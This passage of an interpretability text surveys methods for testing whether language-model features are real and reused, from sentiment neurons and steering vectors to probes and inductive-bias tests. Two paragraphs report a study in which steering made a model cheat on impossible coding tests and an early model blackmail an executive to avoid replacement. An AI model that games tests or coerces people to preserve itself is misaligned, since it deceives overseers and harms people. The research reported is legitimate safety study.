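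Linear maps can mislead too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding one neuron to a language model. Its value is −1 when the subject of a sentence is a man and +1 when it is a woman, but it has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, with a value of, say, −0.5 for singular and +0.5 for plural. A linear map can pick out a diagonal direction halfway between the two. Swapping the value along that diagonal from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" adds 1 to both values. The verb value rises from −0.5 to +0.5, so the model continues with "are" instead of "is". The swap makes it look as though the model uses the subject's gender to choose between a singular and a plural verb.

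The extra neuron is artificial, but Sutter and colleagues found similar false features in trained models, on verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a real feature must match the proposed algorithm under intervention, but a match isn't enough to show the feature is real. Two simple checks would expose the mistake in their example, because silencing the gender neuron alone changes nothing, and the verb direction has the same value for "man" as for "woman" in ordinary runs.

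## What does reuse across tasks add?

An intervention can show that a model uses an internal feature for one kind of output, but the feature may be part of a rule for that output alone. For example, a direction that makes "good" more likely as the next word might not affect the star rating the model gives a review. If a direction found in one task also works in others without refitting, a rule for a single task no longer explains the results. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because two random directions in a layer with 4,096 activations per token are typically nearly at right angles. Their cosine is about 0.016 in size, where 0 means they are at right angles and 1 means they coincide.

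Some kinds of reuse are more informative than others. A language model reads and writes with the same network, and training makes it track sentiment because sentiment helps predict the next word. So a feature that recognises praise should also affect how much praise the model writes. It would be more surprising if a narrow feature also affected how the model interprets a photograph, or whether it cheats on a programming task.

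### One neuron for reading and writing

The best-known example, now mostly of historical interest, is the sentiment neuron mentioned earlier. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without any sentiment labels. A threshold on this neuron alone correctly classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews, and a classifier that used all 4,096 units reached only 92.88%.

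Radford and colleagues also fixed this unit's value at +1 or −1 while the network generated new reviews. One sample generated at +1 began "Best hammock ever!", and one generated at −1 described the product as "A waste of time and money".

The same unit therefore worked for both recognising and producing sentiment. The evidence for production is weaker, because the paper prints five samples for each setting and gives no success rate. Some of the negative samples also contain praise. Radford and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The network's activations were less useful outside its training domain. On Yelp reviews of businesses, a classifier trained on the activations reached 95.22% accuracy, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used only words and short phrases.

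A model's ability to recognise something can also differ from its ability to produce it, as when reward models picked out valid routes that they could not write. *Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) reports a possible case inside GPT-2, among neurons that respond differently to Herman Melville's prose and to GPT-4's imitations of it. Switching off 50 of them raised a score for literary style from 0.793 to 0.997. This is weak evidence because the score comes from surface measures such as word length and punctuation, the samples continue only three prompts, and the largest effect size is 1.4 in the text but 3.12 in the tables. Amplifying the neurons that respond more strongly to Melville also made GPT-2's prose more like his, with shorter words and more semicolons, which suggests that these neurons do help produce the style.

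### Emotion features in Claude

Much stronger evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for features for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt it. The researchers averaged the model's activations over these stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text. This gave one vector per emotion, which they applied to other tasks without refitting.

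The vectors responded to situations as well as to emotional words. In one pair of prompts, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller. The "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers when the dose was 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg, although the two messages differed in only one digit.

The same vectors also predicted and changed the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used for chess players. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with these scores at 0.71. Adding that vector while the model read half of the activities raised their scores by 212 points on average, enough for an activity to win about 77% of comparisons with a previously equal one. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered the scores by 303 points.

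The most distant transfer was to programming. The model received coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, so it could either admit this or cheat. It cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" vector and about 70% of the time when they added it. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect. In one example, adding "desperate" made the model cheat without any visible emotion in its text, so the vector did more than insert emotional words.

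In a similar test, an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Adding a modest amount of "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, and adding the same amount of "calm" lowered it to 0%. Adding "happy" or "sad" also lowered the rate, so neither disturbing the activations nor adding a negative emotion is enough to explain the increase.

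A direction extracted from short stories changed decisions in tasks unrelated to writing stories. This is hard to explain if the feature serves only one task. The result doesn't show that the model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues are careful not to claim that it does.

### How much is shared vocabulary?

Reuse on new texts is weaker evidence if those texts share vocabulary. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this with static word embeddings such as Word2Vec, which ignore context. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that another model wrote from the same instructions, which banned the name of the emotion and its synonyms. Barenholtz represented each story by the average of its words' vectors, which ignores word order.

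Given one story about a particular emotion and one about a different emotion, these averages ranked the pair correctly 84% to 88% of the time on topics the method had not seen. A direction made from only the embedding of the emotion word, without any stories, ranked them correctly 75% to 80% of the time. Stories about grief evidently share many words besides "grief". A vector that recognises emotions in stories on new topics may therefore reflect only which words tend to occur together.

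Barenholtz points out that this baseline can't explain the effects of steering or the response to scenarios where only a quantity changes. Those results are therefore the best evidence that the emotion vectors capture more than vocabulary.

The arrangement of the vectors is less informative. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) compared two open models' representations of emotions with human ratings of how pleasant and intense each emotion is. The arrangement matched the ratings better than chance in 36 of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. Claude's emotion vectors had a similar arrangement, but Sofroniew and colleagues expected simple word embeddings to show it too.

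Barenholtz also tried a harder kind of transfer with probes that predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. A linear probe on Llama-2-7B reached an R² of 0.87 when the test places came from the same continents as the training places. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the training data, the probe's predictions for that continent were worse than guessing the average position every time. This test is severe because the probe had to predict coordinates beyond those in its training data, but it should still have worked if the activations contained a single linear map of the world.

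### Other speakers and photographs

A model may represent an emotion with more than one feature. In dialogues, Sofroniew and colleagues found nearly the same vectors for the current speaker's emotion whether that speaker was the user, the assistant or an invented character, and the vectors for the other speaker's emotion were almost at right angles to these. The model therefore reuses its representation of the current speaker's anger across characters, but represents the other speaker's anger differently.

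A failure to transfer can expose a misleading probe. The same team trained one to detect a speaker's underlying emotion even when the speaker hid it or discussed something else. The probe picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time on new dialogues of the kinds it was trained on. It hardly responded to ordinary documents, and the passages it scored highest contained little emotion. The researchers concluded that the probe might have learned quirks of its training dialogues.

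In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether emotion vectors transfer between text and images in three models that accept both. They extracted vectors for six emotions from stories and, separately, from pictures. They then added each vector to the activations for a photograph of a face and measured how the model's reading of the face changed.

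In Qwen3-VL, adding an emotion's image vector raised the log-probability of that emotion by 4.96 and lowered the others by 1.43 on average. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect. The vectors from stories worked about as well as those from images, though no story contained a face. The edits changed the predicted emotion for 47% of faces but the predicted gender for only 2%. Removing the directions spanned by the six vectors harmed emotion recognition much more than removing the same number of random directions, so the model seems to use those directions in ordinary runs.

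This looks like one feature shared between text and images, which is compatible with the low cosine of 0.15 to 0.31 between the story and image vectors for the same emotion. Suppose each vector has length 1, with a component of 0.5 along a shared direction and the rest along a direction specific to stories or to photographs. If these three directions are perpendicular, the cosine is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Adding either vector still moves the activations equally far along the shared direction, so later layers that read only that direction would respond equally to both.

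But the model might have two separate features that later layers turn into the same answer. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by removing the component the vectors share and testing whether what remains of each still works. Xing and colleagues do show that the two sets of vectors are arranged similarly internally. For most of their image collections, a rotation that matched story vectors to image vectors for five emotions also partly matched the sixth.

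### A classifier built from the model's own embeddings

Engineers can also put a model's internal features to use themselves. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, built a toxicity filter, SASA, without training a second language model. It works as follows:

1. Run the language model on two million online comments that people have rated for toxicity, and record the embedding of each comment's last token.
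2. Compute the average embedding of the non-toxic comments, μ₁, and of the toxic ones, μ₂, along with a matrix Σ that describes how the embeddings vary within each group.
3. Set b = (μ₁ + μ₂)/2, the point halfway between the averages, and w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)/2, a direction that separates the groups.
4. While the model writes, compute the embedding h that each candidate token would produce, and its margin w · (h − b) / |w|. A positive margin means that the text so far is on the non-toxic side.
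5. Convert the candidates' margins into positive numbers that sum to 1, multiply them by a constant β, and add them to the model's own scores for those tokens.

The classifier in the third step comes from Bayes' rule, assuming that the groups are equally common and that their embeddings follow bell-shaped distributions with the same spread. The implied classifier uses the same calculation on words instead of embeddings.

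Ko and colleagues tested SASA on prompts chosen because they tend to draw toxic replies. For each prompt, they generated 25 continuations and recorded the toxicity of the most toxic one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average fell from 0.87 for Llama-2-7B alone to 0.426 with SASA. A method that relies on a separately trained reward model averaged 0.481. SASA made the text somewhat less fluent, as measured by how well a larger model could predict it.

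This shows that a linear classifier can read toxicity from the embeddings, and that a direction learned from other people's comments also works on sentences the model hasn't finished writing. But the engineers added the decoding rule that applies the classifier to the choice of words. Ko and colleagues don't test whether Llama-2 uses the same direction in ordinary generation. The "self" in the title is accurate only in that the embeddings come from the model. When Anthropic's researchers added an emotion vector, they left the decoding rule unchanged, so any change in the output had to come through the model's later layers.

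### Testing a model on invented tasks

The tests so far take a feature and try it elsewhere. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead start with new tasks and ask what a model carries over to them. Their inductive bias probe doesn't examine activations. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalize from a few examples in one way rather than another.

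For the toy reviews, the researcher might propose that the model organises texts by a state, the number of "good"s minus the number of "bad"s. The test would then go like this:

1. Invent a task by giving each state a random label, 0 or 1. For example, every review with one more "good" than "bad" might get a 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on a small number of reviews with these labels.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other reviews.
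4. Repeat this with many invented tasks, starting each time from the original model.
5. Compare the predictions across all the copies. Reviews in the same state should usually get the same prediction, and reviews in different states should often get different ones.

If the model organises reviews by this state, a copy that has seen "good good bad" labelled 1 should also predict 1 for "bad good film good". The labels are arbitrary, so no single prediction is right or wrong, and the test is which texts the copies treat alike.

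Vafa and colleagues tried this on transformers trained on two simple worlds. In one, an agent moves along a line with five positions. The other is Othello, where the state is the arrangement of discs on the board. They used 100 invented tasks with 100 examples each. In the table, 0 is no better than an uninformative model and 1 is perfect, and the untrained networks learned the invented tasks from scratch:

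| World | Network | Same state, same prediction | Different states, different predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | Untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Line | Trained | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Othello | Untrained | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello | Trained | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Training on Othello games did not help the transformer treat identical boards alike, and it made the transformer treat different boards more similarly. Vafa and colleagues suggest this is because different boards can allow the same next moves, and the model was trained only to predict the next move. Among pairs of different boards, those with the same legal moves got more similar predictions than those with different legal moves, and this held for all five kinds of network they tried. When they fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the right one.

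This seems to conflict with Othello-GPT, where editing the decoded board changed the predicted moves to match. Both results could be true, even of a single network. A model may compute the board only to produce a list of legal moves. Fine-tuning could then rely on that list rather than the board, particularly if the list is easier to read from the last layers.

### Orbits without gravity

In the same paper, the researchers simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer of 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

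Under Newtonian mechanics, a planet's motion depends on masses, relative positions and relative velocities. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the model on simple functions of these quantities, the copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar ones. They also fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet, which should obey

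F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They applied it to five samples of solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions in each. The program found a different formula every time, and all five were wrong. According to one of them, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all.

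We shouldn't take these formulas as laws inside the network, because a program that searches for formulas will produce an odd formula whenever the predictions are poor, and may produce a different one for each sample. But the search can work, since it recovered Newton's law from a simple learner that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The transformer's force predictions followed neither Newton's law nor any other single law that the search could find.

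### From Kepler to Newton

In their reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the model's design prevented it from learning about force, and they change three things.

The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. Neighbouring bins started with unrelated embeddings, so the network had to learn from data which positions were close together, and it did so only roughly. A linear probe recovered coordinates from the trained embeddings with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. Calculating gravity requires accurate distances, so Liu and colleagues gave their model the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This made small errors build up when the model predicted many steps ahead, so they added noise to the positions in training, which taught the model to correct such errors.

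They also shortened the context to two positions. The reason is a standard approximation for motion over a short time step Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

With only two positions, a network needs the acceleration, and therefore the force, to predict accurately. With a hundred positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue along the curve, much as Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. Linear probes found what this reasoning predicts, with these approximate R² values:

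| Positions in the context | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the longer context also predicted more accurately, so we couldn't have identified the "Newtonian" network by its accuracy. The change in design altered which quantity was easiest to read from the activations, even though both networks predicted well.

But the reply doesn't overturn the original finding. Liu and colleagues rely on probes, which don't show that the network uses the force, and they didn't run the fine-tuning test. Their solar systems were also simpler, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass. The gravitational pull then depends only on the planet's position, so the network didn't need to infer a mass. The "Keplerian" network also had an R² of 0.9 for force, which means much of the information was available there too.

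### Does fine-tuning reveal what a model represents?

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so success on a new task may come from something the model learned during fine-tuning. Using only a small number of examples limits how much the model can learn at that stage. If 100 examples are enough for a model but not for an untrained copy, the earlier training must have supplied something useful. That could still be information the model never used before fine-tuning, like the direction for agreement that Razin and colleagues' explicit reward models learned to read.

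Failure to reuse a concept is harder to interpret. Suppose a network stores the sentiment of a review as an activation of +1 (favourable) or −1 (unfavourable) and its length as +10 (long) or −10 (short). We fine-tune a linear output on a few reviews in which all the favourable ones are long. Each step of gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the activation it multiplies, so the weight on length grows ten times as fast. That weight also multiplies a number ten times as large, so length affects the output 100 times as much as sentiment does. The fine-tuned model will sort new reviews by length, even though a probe trained on balanced data could read the sentiment perfectly.

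The inductive bias probe would give this network a low score for sentiment, and that score would be correct for the probe's purpose. Vafa and colleagues say they are testing how a model learns, not what its fixed representations encode. A low score is evidence that the model doesn't readily reuse a state in new tasks, but the model may still represent that state and use it in its original task. A fractured mechanism, like the one in the trained skull network, could also produce good prediction and poor transfer.

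The test also depends on which state the researcher proposes. A network that represents orbits as ellipses would do badly on a test for Newtonian states, even though an ellipse summarizes an orbit well. The results still have practical value, because the Othello models that scored better on the inductive bias probe also did better on new tasks that depended on the board, such as judging which player had more discs.

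### Changing the prior or the payoff

Vision scientists faced a similar problem when studying people. In many experiments, people combine uncertain evidence almost as well as an ideal Bayesian observer. In *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception* (2009), Laurence Maloney and Pascal Mamassian argued that this is only weak evidence that people carry out the Bayesian calculation, because quite different processes can perform almost as well. For example, someone might learn by trial and error which response works best for each stimulus.

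They proposed testing for transfer. An ideal observer combines a prior, a likelihood and a payoff, which is what each outcome is worth. If a person represents these separately and an experimenter changes one, the others should carry over, and the person should respond well in the new situation without practice. Someone who has only learned which response goes with which stimulus will have to learn again.

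In the toy reviews, where each "good" triples the odds that a review is positive, a language model would have to adjust its threshold for answering "positive" to the priors and to how bad each kind of mistake is. If the priors are equal and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best policy is to answer "positive" whenever there are more "good"s than "bad"s. If instead only one review in ten is positive, the likelihood ratio must exceed 9, so the "good"s must outnumber the "bad"s by at least three. The threshold is also 9 if the priors are equal but wrongly answering "positive" is nine times as bad as wrongly answering "negative". If both changes apply, the ratio must exceed 81, so the lead must be at least five.

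A model could learn about the rare positives in one task and the unequal costs in another, then be tested on a task with both. If it immediately required a lead of five, it would be combining components it had learned separately. A model that had memorised a threshold for each task would have no threshold for the combination. Researchers could describe the new prior or costs in the prompt to avoid changing the model through fine-tuning.

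Researchers would need to apply the test to the model's own decisions. The implied classifier passes automatically, because the analyst can put any prior into Bayes' rule and choose any threshold. A model that reasons in writing might also pass by working out the odds step by step, as some models did when Filbry and colleagues supplied the probabilities. To connect success to an internal feature, researchers could swap the feature's value between two reviews under each prior and each set of costs. If one feature provides the evidence in every case, the same swap should always shift the log-odds behind the decision by the same amount, and only the threshold should differ.
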